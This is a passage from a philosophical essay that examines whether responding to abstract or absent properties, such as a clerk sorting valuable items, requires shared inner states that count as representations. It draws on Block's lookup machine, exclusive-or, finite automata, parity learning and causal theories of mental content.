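Degenaar and Myin took Clark and Toribio to be claiming that representations are necessary, and according to Facchin, Farid Zahnoun did too. The text favours Facchin's reading of the argument as an empirical challenge. The disclaimer he quotes explicitly covers "selective response to rather abstract kinds of features". Even the sentence from which Degenaar and Myin take their description of representation-hungry cases includes the qualifier "(prima facie)", and when Clark and Toribio discuss the robots and the governor, they say only that the scepticism is premature. Clark's phrase "very hard to see how" in *Being There* likewise expresses difficulty. Schlosser similarly writes that it is very difficult to see how one could explain such cases without representations.

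Some philosophers did hold the stronger thesis, though. Degenaar and Myin quote a 2011 encyclopedia article in which Robert Wilson and Lucia Foglia wrote that a theory of intelligent behaviour without representations "faces insuperable difficulties", citing representation-hungry problems in support. By then many philosophers were treating Clark and Toribio's 1994 challenge as one that could never be met. Degenaar and Myin's criticism is fair to those philosophers, though less fair to Clark and Toribio.

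The criticism still applies to Clark and Toribio on the milder reading. If bringing many signals together gives no reason to call the resulting state a representation, it gives no *prima facie* reason either. They would still need to say what, besides convergence, makes the auditor's inner item about the Pope.

Later work can also meet an empirical challenge. In 2009 Anthony Chemero, a philosopher sympathetic to Gibson, pointed to a model of imagined action that Iris van Rooij and her colleagues had built without representations. Facchin lists later accounts of pretence and mathematical thinking, but concedes that attempts to meet the challenge have so far failed to convince representationalists. Imagined action and pretence mainly concern absent things rather than abstract properties, so an account of either would not explain the example of the tray of valuable items.

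### Did they build the answer into the question?

According to Facchin, Ramsey offers another reading in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), which treats the argument as conceptual. On this reading, Clark and Toribio describe representation-hungry tasks as thinking or reasoning about something. Thinking and reasoning are representational by definition, so it is no surprise that explaining them requires representations. Facchin replies that not all representation-hungry tasks have representational definitions.

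Ramsey's reading fits only one of Clark and Toribio's two conditions. The condition about the absent refers to "reasoning about" states of affairs, as does Clark's restatement in *Being There*. But the condition about the abstract, which covers open-ended disjunctive properties, uses the phrase "selectively sensitive", at least as Clark and Toribio stated it in 1994, and a spark plug can be selectively sensitive. Clark's move from response to reasoning strengthened his argument for a shared state, but it also left the argument more open to the suspicion that "reasoning" already means operating on representations.

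Describing the clerk's behaviour without the word avoids the suspicion. She sorts the items, and what she does next with each one depends on whether it is valuable and on what else she has recently learned. This description is neutral about what goes on inside her.

Degenaar and Myin imagine a defender who keeps the definition, stipulating that any capacity for dealing with the abstract is representational and that any inner state that plays a part in the capacity is too. They borrow Chemero's description of such a move as an attempt to "win an argument by redefining terms". No discovery in neuroscience could then count for or against the claim that the states represent. The inner states would also count as representational only because the capacity does, so they couldn't explain why the capacity is representational.

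### Degrees of representation

Clark and Toribio thought the debate had shown that simply dividing systems into representational and non-representational was too crude, so they proposed a continuum of degrees and types of representation.

The governor would presumably be near the bottom of this scale, since its arms move only while the engine is moving them. The rewired sorting machine, in which all the detectors close one relay, would be somewhat higher, because different inputs produce one state that several later processes use. The clerk is higher still, because she can keep using her judgment about the merchant's promise after she has locked the promise away, and can combine that judgment with news about burglars.

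On this view, (R) is a matter of how much a shared state does, and two people may agree on every fact about the relay and still disagree about whether to call it a representation. The challenge to the critics also becomes a matter of degree, since the less an agent can rely on a signal from its target, the stronger the case for an inner stand-in. But placing systems on a continuum does not settle which abilities should move a system up it. A system may have convergence, use when the object is out of sight, or the capacity for error without having the other two.

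In 2025 J. D. Grayot proposed redefining the class of representation-hungry problems in a *Mind & Language* article, *Representation hunger: Reformulating the "problem-domain" of truly complex cognition*. Facchin finds the analysis interesting but says that it "completely misses the mark". He argues that Clark and Toribio spent about two pages explaining which problems they meant, and would have written about complex or high-level cognition if they had meant that. He adds that Clark kept to the absent and the abstract in later work, including a 1997 paper with Chris Thornton.

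This objection is weak against a reformulation, because someone who proposes a better class of problems need not claim that Clark and Toribio had it in mind. Facchin also replies that opponents of representation have already offered accounts of some clearly complex activities, such as mathematics and decision making. That reply would apply to a redrawn class too.

Clark and Toribio's second condition covers any agent that responds selectively to an open-ended disjunctive property, however little thinking it does, so a pigeon that could tell valuable things from worthless ones would qualify. If only complex cognition counts, the pigeon may not qualify, and the variety of the things it sorts would no longer be enough to raise the question of whether it needs internal representations.

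## Does giving one response to many conditions force a shared inner state?

Fodor pictured many different inputs leading to one inner state, as did Clark and Toribio. Several results about functions and simple machines bear on whether a system has to work that way, and we can use them without deciding whether the machines represent anything.

The convergence claim (C) leaves out the final response because every sorter gives all the valuable items the same one. A state just before the response can be shared just as trivially. If one motor pushes every valuable item to the left, the same current runs through its wire each time. We can also rewrite any rule that sends items left or right as two steps, one that labels each item "valuable" or "worthless" and one that sends the valuable ones left. The first step is just the original rule with different labels, so this also works for a rule that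 sends everything over ten grams to the left, which nobody would think needed a special inner state.

So (C) has to be about how a machine arrives at its response. The case-by-case machine and the relay machine sort every item the same way, so they compute the same *function*, meaning the same pairing of inputs with outputs. But only the relay machine has a shared inner state, so we can't identify the machine from the pairing alone. Computing certain functions might still require a part like the relay.

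### Looking up the answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He described a machine that could do this by looking up its replies, yet in his view had only "the intelligence of a toaster". A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so there are finitely many hour-long typed conversations. Block imagined programmers listing every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

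A sorter could work the same way. It would store a picture of every item it might meet, with "left" or "right" beside each one. Coins and cheques would have separate entries, and the entries for valuable things would share only the word "left", which is the response.

A table could cover an open-ended property, even though the list of realisers is never complete, if only finitely many sensory inputs are possible in a given time. Block also extends his argument from typed sentences to a robot with senses. He imagines Martians whose eyes produce grids of black and white dots, like newspaper pictures. There are only finitely many grids of a given size, and so only finitely many sequences of them in a given time. He thinks the same holds for human senses if we round off differences too small to affect the brain or behaviour. If so, the clerk can receive only finitely many visual inputs in a working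 day, and a table could have an entry for each. Any form of payment that somebody invents next year will produce one of those inputs.

The table would be enormous, because a grid of 100 by 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰¹⁰. Block considers a similar objection to his own machine. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, and there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences, the number of possible strings is 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. The same reply works against the necessity claim (N) in its strongest, logical form.

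The table's size is one difficulty. Another is that whoever fills it in must know in advance which patterns will come from valuable things. Block discusses a related objection, that a machine whose responses were recorded last year could not talk about this year's news. He answers that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who knows nothing of the last twenty-five years, or could reprogram the machine periodically. Neither option helps the sorter much. A Crusoe who has never heard of cheques will sort them wrongly, and if engineers have to add each new form of payment, the engineers, not the sorter, recognise that it is valuable. Block likewise credits his own machine's cleverness entirely to its programmers.

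### When one step is too few

Some properties do require a machine to take an extra step between the input and the response. Suppose a shop stamps each voucher red or blue when issuing it, and adds the other colour when a customer spends it. A voucher is good if it has exactly one stamp, and worthless if it has both or neither. Logicians call this pattern *exclusive-or*.

Suppose a machine sorts the vouchers by a single weighted sum, with *r* points for a red stamp and *b* points for a blue one, and pushes a voucher left if its total is greater than a threshold *t*. A blank voucher scores zero and must not go left, so *t* is at least zero. Either stamp alone must be enough to send a voucher left, so *r* and *b* are each greater than *t*. But then *r* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so whatever the weights, a voucher with both stamps goes left too, which it should not. Marvin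 Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits of this kind famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

An intermediate step solves the problem, and an engineer could add one in several ways. She could build one detector for "red without blue" and another for "blue without red", and have the machine push left if either fires. Each kind of good voucher would then have its own route. Or she could keep the weighted sum and add a detector for "both stamps", which subtracts enough points to keep spent vouchers on the right. This detector fires only for worthless vouchers. In both designs, no part upstream of the response is in one state for all the good vouchers and in another for all the rest. Exclusive-or therefore shows that a machine of this type needs an intermediate step, but not that it needs a single state for the property.

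For any finite set of items, the intermediate step can even be random. Suppose there are forty objects, and the sorter's sensors are connected to forty units. Each unit adds up the measurements using random weights and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, giving the sorter forty new numbers for each object. For almost any random weights, the sorter can split the objects into any two groups using a single weighted sum of these numbers.

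Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many splits are possible. If *N* points have no special alignment, each point consists of *d* numbers, and the threshold is zero, the number of ways that a weighted sum can split the points in two is

*D*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [ C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d* − 1) ],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For forty objects and forty units, this gives 2⁴⁰, which is every possible split. With twenty units it gives exactly half of them, and with ten units about one in 1,900.

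The random layer has no special connection with value. If the owner decides to sort by age instead, the engineer can keep the layer and change only the final sum. The valuable objects first produce a common state in that sum, and the sum is the response, so (C) is false of this sorter even though it sorts all forty objects correctly. A researcher studying a brain or network may therefore be able to read an object's value from a layer with a weighted sum even when the layer contains no shared state for value.

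Random units do not ensure that the sorter handles new cases correctly. Suppose the sorter has forty-one units, and its owner trains it on the forty objects and then gives it a new one. Forty-one units are enough to split forty-one objects in every possible way, so weights that sort the first forty correctly can put the new object on either side. Where it goes depends on which of those weights the training procedure chose.

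### Machines with a history

So far each item has been a fixed pattern, but an item's value often depends on what has happened to it. Suppose the shop now uses only one colour of stamp. The first stamp makes a voucher good, the second cancels it, the third renews it, and so on without limit. A machine reads the stamps in order and must show a green light whenever the voucher is good.

A voucher is good if it has been stamped once, three times, five times and so on. A machine with two states can handle all these histories by switching state at every stamp. It is a *deterministic finite automaton*, which means that it has a fixed, finite number of states and that its current state and next input together determine its next state.

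The Myhill–Nerode theorem, proved in 1957, gives the number of states such a machine needs. Two histories are *distinguishable* if the same further series of events could follow both and call for a green light after only one. A correct machine must be in different states after two distinguishable histories, because from the same state, the same further events would produce the same light. So it needs at least one state for each group of histories that no further events can distinguish. If there are finitely many groups, the smallest correct machine has exactly one state for each.

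This strictly requires a machine to keep some histories apart, whereas (C) is about bringing histories together. Only the smallest machine has to send all equivalent histories to one state. A machine that counts stamps up to four and then starts again has four states and shows the same lights as the smallest machine. Its light is green after one stamp and after three, but the machine is in a different state each time, and nothing brings the two histories together before the light.

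A finite machine that can read infinitely many histories must end up in the same state after some of them, because it has only finitely many states. But the histories that turn the light green need not all lead to the same state. A machine that counts to a thousand and then starts over has five hundred separate states in which the light is green.

Block's paper describes another kind of merging. In one version of his conversation machine, the programmers replace the list of strings with a tree, in which conversations that begin with the same sentences share a trunk and branch where they start to differ. This avoids much repetition, but the tree merges conversations only where they have the same past. If two different openings call for exactly the same replies from then on, the tree still has two branches and repeats the later sentences in both. The smallest automaton merges histories that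 call for the same treatment in future, however different their pasts. (C) concerns the automaton's kind of merging, since a coin and a cheque look nothing alike.

Even so, the smallest machine that could do the clerk's job would not enter the same state for every valuable thing. If the bank fails, the cheque becomes worthless but the coin does not. The theorem therefore implies that a clerk who will respond correctly to news of the failure must be in a different total state after judging the cheque than after judging the coin.

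So (C) is false of a competent clerk's total inner state and can be true only of part of it. Perhaps one part is the same for the coin and the cheque, because both are good for payment, while another part differs because only the cheque depends on the bank. The theorem is about the number of total states, so we can't infer from it whether a machine divides its states into parts like these or has a separate state for each combination.

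### Cases that nobody has listed

No real machine could store 10³⁰¹⁰ entries, so a machine that handles an open-ended list must compute the right answer for items it has no entry for. It could use several rules to do this. One rule about alloy and weight might cover every coin that a mint will ever strike, and another about signatures and accounts might cover every cheque. Each rule applies to an unlimited number of items, so a machine with these two rules and two motors handles an unlimited list with nothing shared between coins and cheques. It fails when somebody invents a form of payment that neither rule covers.

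An engineer can write such rules because she already knows what makes coins and cheques valuable, but a learner has to discover them from examples. Clark and Thornton (1997), in *Trading spaces*, distinguished two types of learning problem. In a type-1 problem, the learner can find the regularity in the raw data by noticing how often particular measurements go with particular answers. In a type-2 problem, the learner can find it only after systematically recoding the data, typically because the answer depends on how the measurements relate to one another.

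Parity is the extreme example. Suppose a string of four binary digits is "good" if it has an odd number of ones. Half of the sixteen possible strings are good, and so are half of those that begin with 1 and half of those that begin with 0, so knowing the first digit doesn't help. Neither does knowing any other single digit, or any combination of two or three. Similarity is misleading, because changing one digit always changes the answer. A learner that has seen fifteen of the strings and guesses the last one from the strings most like it will always be wrong.

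Now suppose the learner first replaces each string with the number of ones in it. Each string becomes a number from 0 to 4, and the good strings are those that become 1 or 3. If the learner then replaces this number with its remainder after division by two, it needs only one good string and one bad string to learn the rule. The same recoding works for strings of any length, including strings much longer than any the learner has seen.

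Clark and Thornton argue that a learner cannot in general find a useful recoding by brute-force search, because there are infinitely many ways to recode a set of data. They mention the possibility that evolution supplies the right recodings, but they don't pursue it. They propose instead that learners reuse what they have already achieved through simpler learning. A child who has learned to count for some other reason can apply that skill to the strings, which leaves a type-1 problem.

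Being valuable seems to be a type-2 property when a learner has only pictures to go on, because a genuine note looks more like a forgery than like a coin. It would help the clerk's apprentice to recode each item by who accepts it from whom. If she has already learned to notice this, she can describe a form of payment she has never seen in the same way.

This is a reason to expect *something* shared before the response, since a recoding helps only if it makes unlike items more alike. But the parity example shows that the property need not have a single state. After counting the ones, the learner is in different states for strings with one 1 and strings with three, though all of them are good, and then only has to check the count against a short list of good numbers. Similarly, the apprentice might divide valuable things into those that people accept from anyone and those that they accept only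 from someone they trust, and have no single inner state for both.

### Teaching an eleventh response

With twenty kinds of valuable item and ten uses for a judgment of value, the clerk needs two hundred separate links, or thirty through a shared state. In general, *m* kinds and *n* responses require *m* × *n* separate links, or *m* + *n* through a shared state. A creature with only one response to the same twenty kinds would need twenty-one links with a shared state and twenty without it. With two kinds and two responses, both arrangements need four links. The shared state needs fewer links whenever there are at least two of each and more than two of either.

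The saving is still weak evidence for a *single* shared state. Suppose ten of the twenty kinds are metal and ten are paper, and the clerk has one inner state for valuable metal things and another for valuable paper things. She needs twenty links into these states and ten out of each. That makes forty, which is not many more than the thirty she would need with a single state.

We can tell these arrangements apart much better by teaching the clerk something new. Suppose her employer wants her to photograph every valuable item before locking it away, and demonstrates with one cheque.

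| Arrangement | Links for ten responses | Kinds she photographs after one lesson with a cheque |
|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | 200 | 1 |
| One state for metal, one for paper | 40 | 10 |
| One shared state | 30 | 20 |

If she has a separate route for each kind, the lesson only adds a link from cheques to photographing. She still locks coins away without taking a picture, and she needs nineteen more lessons to cover the other kinds. If she has one shared state, the new link starts from that state, so a single lesson is enough for all twenty kinds.

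If a lesson changes only the parts of a system that are active during it, and the route from coins to responses shares no parts with the route from cheques, then a lesson with a cheque cannot change what the system does with coins. So if such a lesson does make the clerk photograph coins, at least one of these assumptions is false.

She might violate the assumption about learning. A learning mechanism could copy each new link from one kind of valuable item to the other nineteen. The routes would remain separate, and strictly speaking (C) would be false, because no state would arise whenever a valuable item appeared. But the mechanism would need some record of which twenty kinds belong together, so the grouping would still exist inside the system.

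Even if the routes share a part, the proof doesn't show what it is. The clerk might apply a lesson about cheques to banknotes just because both are made of paper. Carry-over from cheques to coins is better evidence of a shared inner state, because cheques and coins have little in common besides their value. But the common factor may still be outside the clerk. Suppose she puts every valuable item on the left of her desk before doing anything else with it. When she is taught to photograph cheques, she may learn to photograph whatever is on the left, including coins. The lesson then carries over because her earlier response put both in the same place, and she can see where they are.

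A lesson can also carry over too far. If her employer shows her how to put a cheque in a fireproof box, a shared state for value would lead her to put the coins in it too, where they take up space needlessly. To avoid this, she must also track what kind of thing each item is, as she had to when the bank failed.

### Which systems need one?

None of these results supports (N) if "could not" means logical impossibility. Block's table, the random layer and the voucher machine that counts in fours all give the right responses without one inner state for the property.

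The case for finite systems is stronger but still incomplete. A finite machine that deals with endlessly many realisers must treat many of them alike before it responds, though it may sort them into several groups. A defender of (N) could again point out that some form of payment will eventually fall outside any fixed set of groups. Block's discussion of combinatorial explosion suggests a reply. To exclude his machine, a critic might define intelligence as giving sensible replies while averting an explosion in the search required. Block asks whether this means avoiding the explosion altogether or only postponing it for long enough. People may not qualify as intelligent if they have to avoid it altogether, but if postponing it is enough, a version of his machine may qualify too, especially with memory-saving tricks such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English.

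The defender of (N) faces a similar choice. A sorter with a thousand good rules will eventually fail, but so will the clerk, when she meets a form of payment she can't make sense of. If we allow her normal limits of error, we must allow the sorter the same. The sorter might then respond selectively for years with no state that covers all thousand rules.

The results support (N) best for systems that learn, mainly those that transfer a new response from one realiser to very different ones. If nothing outside such a system connects the realisers, and learning changes only the parts in use at the time, then the routes from those realisers must share something before the response. The support is weaker for a learner that only sorts unfamiliar items correctly, because it needs a helpful recoding but not necessarily a single state. Experiments are needed to determine whether artificial networks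 develop shared states when trained on many tasks.

Reasoning as Clark described it depends on this kind of carry-over, since the clerk can use a judgment of value in ways nobody has taught her. That makes (C) plausible for reasoners like her, but it doesn't yet support the representation claim (R), because the relay machine allows the same carry-over. If an engineer connects a lamp to the relay and tests it with a cheque, the lamp will also light for every good coin and banknote.

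## Does a shared inner state count as a representation?

Suppose the clerk's brain, like the relay machine, has a shared inner state for value. The representation claim (R) adds that this state stands for value and can misrepresent it. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, would make that true.

Degenaar and Myin's example of a piece of iron is the simplest reason to doubt that a shared inner state counts as a representation. Different kinds of causes can make the iron move in the same way, but its movement represents none of them. In a footnote, they allow that a cognitive process might be representational because of its wider role, but they point out that this is a different argument from one based on the variety of the inputs.

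The iron is a weak comparison in one respect, because nothing uses its movement. Ramsey's spark plug is a better comparison, because the car's speed depends on the plug's firing rate, as the engineers intended. If the plug's firing is still not a representation, then convergence and use together are not enough for representation either.

Ramsey complains more broadly that cognitive scientists kept talking of representations after giving up the theories that had justified the term. *Representation Reconsidered* opens with a parallel from astronomy. Solid spheres had once explained how the stars kept their positions while circling the Earth. Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns instead, so the stars no longer needed anything to hold them, but he and others kept the spheres. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, summarises Ramsey's survey as finding that only the structured representations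 of the computational theory of mind deserve the name, and that the other things scientists call representations are more like receptors, transducers or causal go-betweens. The relay looks very much like a causal go-between.

### Does the variety of the inputs make any difference?

We can apply Degenaar and Myin's comparison between a shared state and a single signal to the sorting machine. Suppose every mint, bank and merchant began marking valuable things with the same dye that forgers could not obtain. An engineer could replace the three detectors with one dye detector, and the relay would drive the motor, the counter and the printer as before. If the relay represents nothing when the dye detector closes it, it is hard to see why it would represent value when the three detectors do.

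Someone who thinks that the relay represents value even in the dyed world can accept the symmetry and still keep (R). Degenaar and Myin leave room for this, since they conclude that whether the abstract cases require representations depends on whether more basic cases do. Their argument removes variety as an *extra* reason to believe (R), but it does not settle whether (R) is true.

In his 2026 preprint, Facchin argues that representationalists have no easy cases left to compare with representation-hungry ones. On their usual theories of vision, a circular image on the retina could come from a sphere of one size or from a sphere twice as large and twice as far away. No signal is unique to either, so every visible object is abstract in Clark and Toribio's sense. On their usual theories of movement, signals from the moving body reach the brain too late to control the movement, so the body counts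 as absent. Yet Clark and Toribio conceded that simple robots coordinate sensing with movement without representations. Facchin concludes that, on representationalists' own assumptions, their opponents have already explained some representation-hungry tasks.

This argument is a little hasty. Clark and Toribio's concession was about particular robots, and a robot can turn away from a wall without working out the wall's size. If a robot could judge true sizes at any distance, its critics and defenders would disagree about whether its inner states represented size. But Facchin is right about the narrower point that if ambiguous signals were enough to establish (R), ordinary eyesight would establish it, and the examples about the Pope would be unnecessary.

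### A capacity and its parts

Farid Zahnoun objects instead that the argument confuses what has to be explained with what explains it. The clerk's ability to treat things as valuable needs explaining, and we naturally describe that ability as being *about* value. The argument then explains it by positing something inside her that is also about value. Zahnoun thinks much of the argument's appeal comes from an unscientific principle that like causes like. A choir can sing a chord although no single singer does, and perhaps the clerk can treat things as valuable although no state inside her is about value.

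The word "representation" is ambiguous, which is part of the trouble. Facchin distinguishes a person's beliefs and desires from the inner states that cognitive scientists postulate, and both from public representations such as paintings and stop signs. The belief that the cheque is good belongs to the clerk as a person, whereas (R) is about a state inside her, understood as a concrete stand-in. Zahnoun calls this conception "reified". Radical enactivists, as Facchin describes them, accept that some cognition involves content but deny that physical items in the head carry it. So they can agree that the clerk thinks about value and still reject (R).

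Zahnoun's charge is fair against anyone who infers (R) just from how we describe the clerk's task. It is less effective against someone who has examined the clerk's brain and found a state that arises in response to valuable things, persists after they are gone and changes what she does next. That person isn't relying on the idea that like causes like, but they still need to say what a state has to do to count as a representation.

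### What else must the state do?

Ramsey called this demand the "job description challenge". In *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, Lee and Calder (2023) say that a state meets the challenge if it plays a recognisably representational role. Philosophers have proposed several such roles, and the relay plays some of them.

The modest account requires only information that guides behaviour. The iron's movement doesn't guide any behaviour, so it isn't a representation, but the spark plug's firing rate and the relay both qualify. Clark and Toribio can accept this, since their continuum allows for very slight representations at the bottom. But (R) then adds little to (C), because a state that many conditions produce and that later processing uses will nearly always carry some information about those conditions.

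Haugeland's stricter definition requires a representation to stand in for something that isn't reliably present and to belong to a general representational scheme. Facchin objects that mentioning a representational scheme makes the definition circular. One can avoid the circularity by defining a scheme as a set of states that vary or combine in a regular way, as the marks on a map do.

On that reading, the spark plug fails because the pedals are connected to the engine whenever the firing rate matters. The relay also fails, because it has only two positions and they do not combine with anything. The clerk does much better, since after locking the merchant's promise away she can still use her judgment about it and combine that judgment with news.

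An example from Degenaar and Myin shows that responding to something absent is, by itself, weak evidence of representation. A woman has walked round a sideboard in her hallway for years. After somebody removes it, she still takes the same curve in the dark. She may be doing exactly what she did before, so if her earlier movements involved no representation, removing the sideboard can't have introduced one. The same goes for a relay with a latch that keeps it closed after the cheque has gone. The clerk is different because she does different things with her judgment as she learns more, whether or not the promise is in front of her.

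Ward (2026) defends a related requirement for *directive* states, which specify what a system is to bring about. Ward argues that ascribing content to such a state is useful for explanation when the state can help to bring about an outcome through different sorts of behaviour, so the state must be separable from any particular behaviour. The clerk's aim of keeping valuables safe meets this requirement. She usually locks them up, but if the safe is broken she takes them to the bank, and if the bank is shut she hides them. The relay does not meet it, because it always drives the same three devices, and if the motor jams it has no other way of getting a cheque to the left.

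These requirements concern what happens after the inputs have converged. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives more weight to the inputs. Shea emphasises outcomes that a system reaches robustly, from many different inputs, because learning, selection or design has made it do so. An inner state represents a condition when we need its correlation with that condition to explain the system's success. On this view, the relay's position is a fairly good candidate for a representation of value. The outcome is getting valuable things to the left, coins and cheques are the different inputs, and the relay succeeds because its position matches the items' value.

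The spark plug does badly, since pressing the pedal further changes the car's speed instead of preserving it. The cruise control does hold one speed uphill and downhill, and some state inside it may well count as representing speed. A critic can also point out that the case-by-case machine sorts as robustly as the relay machine without any shared state, so robust success alone does not show that anything inside a system represents value.

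Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), connects representation in perception with *perceptual constancy*, the capacity to perceive something as the same while the stimulation changes. A coin one metre away casts an image half as wide as it does at half a metre, but it looks the same size. The visual system can recover the coin's width because, for a coin seen face on, width is proportional to image width multiplied by distance. The clerk's judgments of value don't show this kind of constancy. Many different images lead the clerk to the same judgment, but no rule relates the look of a coin to the look of a cheque in the way that one rule relates all the images of a coin to its size. Constancy therefore gives us a reason to say that the clerk's visual system represents size and shape, but not that it represents value. The iron, the spark plug and the relay show no perceptual constancy.

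Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) distinguishes animals that track something by a single cue from those that use several. Relying on a single cue is risky where other creatures profit from faking it, and forgers put the clerk in much the same position. It is easy to confuse several cues to *one* thing with one cue to each of several kinds of thing. Adding routes for new realisers makes a sorter easier to fool, while adding cues that have to agree makes it harder. Suppose five independent detectors each wrongly accept one worthless item in a hundred. If the relay closes whenever any detector accepts an item, it will close for about 4.9 per cent of worthless items (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049). If it closes only when two particular detectors both accept it, it will close for one in ten thousand.

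The spark plug has several routes but does not check one against another. The relay machine checks a little, since its cheque detector examines both the signature and the account. The clerk checks a great deal, and will look again at a banknote that feels right if a stranger has just offered her forty of them at half price.

Lee and Calder argue that some representations work like maps. Their example is the rat's hippocampus, where cells fire when the rat is at particular places, and the strengths of the connections between cells correspond to distances in the rat's surroundings. For a state to represent in this way, its structure must correspond to the structure of something relevant to the task and must guide action. The system must also be able to use the state "offline", as when a rat plans a route, and to detect mismatches between the state and the world. Lee and Calder consider these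 conditions jointly sufficient for representation, and allow that other states may represent in other ways.

A relay with two positions has too little structure to correspond to much. A sorter whose inner voltage rose with an item's worth would have more, because the order of the voltages would match the order of the values, with a fifty-pound promise producing a higher voltage than a coin. The sorter would still need some way to detect its mistakes before the voltage counted as a representation.

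| Criterion | Iron | Spark plug | Relay sorter | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information and guides behaviour | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stand-in for what is not reliably present (Haugeland) | No | No | No | Yes |
| One outcome from many inputs (Shea) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Perceptual constancy (Burge) | No | No | No | For size and shape, not value |
| Several cues to one thing (Sterelny) | No | No | In part | Yes |
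| Map-like, usable offline, errors detectable | No | No | No | Possibly |

The clerk scores better than the relay mostly for reasons unrelated to the variety of valuable things. She can use her judgment when the object is out of sight, combine it with other information and correct it. A person who sorted only coins could do the same. So Degenaar and Myin seem right that variety is not what makes a state a representation, though Shea's criterion is a partial exception.

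### Valuable, or coin-or-note-or-cheque?

Suppose the clerk's state does represent something. It arises when she sees coins, notes and cheques, and sometimes when she sees a good forgery. Why say it represents *valuable* rather than *coin or note or cheque*, or *valuable or well forged*?

This is the *disjunction problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known statement to a 1984 paper by Fodor, and explains it with dogs and foxes. Causal theories start from the idea that a state means *dog* because dogs cause it. But a fox on a dark night may cause it too. If we say that the state means *dog or fox*, it was correct both times. We can explain away any apparent error like this, by adding its cause to the content. Since (R) requires that the state can be wrong, a defender of (R) needs a principled way to limit which causes are included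 in the content.

Properties like value raise two difficulties. One concerns forgeries, and also arises for dogs and acorns. The other concerns the list of realisers. If that list were closed, so that all coins, notes and cheques were valuable and nothing else ever could be, *valuable* and *coin or note or cheque* would apply to exactly the same things, and no object could settle which interpretation was right.

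Because the property is open-ended, the list and value interpretations disagree about some objects. The merchant's promise is valuable but not on the list, so if the clerk's state arises for it, she is mistaken on the list interpretation and right on the value interpretation. The verdicts are reversed for a coin that the mint has withdrawn, which is on the list but no longer valuable. We can therefore look at what she does as new realisers appear and old ones lapse. If she starts to accept the promise and stops accepting the withdrawn coin, the original list is a poor account of what her state is about.

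A critic can always write a longer list, adding promises and removing withdrawn coins, until it fits everything the clerk has ever done. But each revision comes after the event, and the only way to predict the next one is to ask what will be good for payment, so *valuable* is the better hypothesis about her. This reasoning doesn't extend to the relay machine, which keeps accepting withdrawn coins until an engineer adjusts it, because a list of what its detectors accept already predicts everything it does.

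Prediction alone does not provide a theory of content, which must also explain what makes the state *mean* one thing. The main causal theories explain this differently.

### Normal conditions and functions

Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 that only the causes that operate in normal conditions determine a state's content. A tree adds a ring each year if the weather is normal, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even though a terrible summer may leave no ring. The proposal excludes some unwanted causes, such as a drug that produces the clerk's state or a button she mistakes for a coin in bad light, because those conditions are not normal. It does not exclude a forgery that deceives her in good light. It also does not help with the list, since coins, notes and cheques all produce the state in normal conditions. It is also unclear what the normal conditions would be for recognising a form of payment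 that does not exist yet.

Other theories appeal to the state's function. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, some rabbits develop neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. These rabbits survive more often, so the neurons' function is to register dogs, and they misfire if a fox sets them off. Critics object that neurons sensitive to anything that looks like a dog would have helped the rabbits just as much. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander reply that look-alikes don't eat rabbits, so the rabbits survived because they avoided dogs. Nicholas Agar responds that, by this reasoning, the neurons should mean *predator of such and such characteristics*, since predators are what the rabbits need to avoid.

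Although the rejoinder was meant as an objection, it supports the defender of abstract contents. The clerk's firm profits because the object is good for payment, not because it is made of metal or paper. This holds for both the cheque and the coin. If a state's content is whatever explains the benefit of having the state, *valuable* is a better candidate than the list.

Two problems remain. The first is that natural selection can hardly have shaped neurons for cheques. In the encyclopedia's version of this worry, we would need innate ideas of skyscrapers and movie stars. The second is that the function comes from past successes, all of which involved forms of payment that already existed. A sceptic may therefore propose *valuable thing of a kind in use so far*. One can answer that being of a kind in use so far did not contribute to those successes. But that requires us to decide which of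 several properties present at once was responsible, and these usually included *wanted by thieves*.

Fred Dretske's theory avoids innate ideas of cheques by holding that a state acquires its function through learning. An employer trains the apprentice until her state responds to valuable things, and any response to something else after that is an error. Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning stops. If a good forgery deceives the apprentice the day after her training, it would have deceived her the day before as well, so we could just as well say that she learned to recognise *valuable things and good forgeries*. The employer meant her to learn *valuable*, but a theory that is supposed to explain where content comes from cannot assume the content of the employer's intentions.

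Open-endedness makes Fodor's objection harder to answer, because someone who has to deal with new forms of payment never finishes learning. But it also suggests a possible repair, because the apprentice's later mistakes have consequences that do not depend on what her employer had in mind. A bank refuses the forged note, the firm loses fifty pounds, and she examines the next note more carefully. If such losses change the state, we can look for its content in whatever they move it towards. This is close to the detectable error that Lee and Calder ask for. It does not cover a forgery that every bank accepts for ever, because that forgery will never produce a correction.

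### Dependence between causes

Fodor's own theory, developed from 1987 onwards, compares the state's causes with one another. Forged notes trigger the clerk's state only because genuine notes do. If genuine notes stopped triggering it, forgeries would stop too. But if forgeries became too clumsy to deceive her, genuine notes would still trigger it. The dependence runs one way, so the state means *genuine note* and her response to a forgery is a mistake. More exactly, a state means X if it is a law that Xs cause it, and everything else that causes it does so only because Xs do. This dependence holds at a given time, regardless of which causal link came first.

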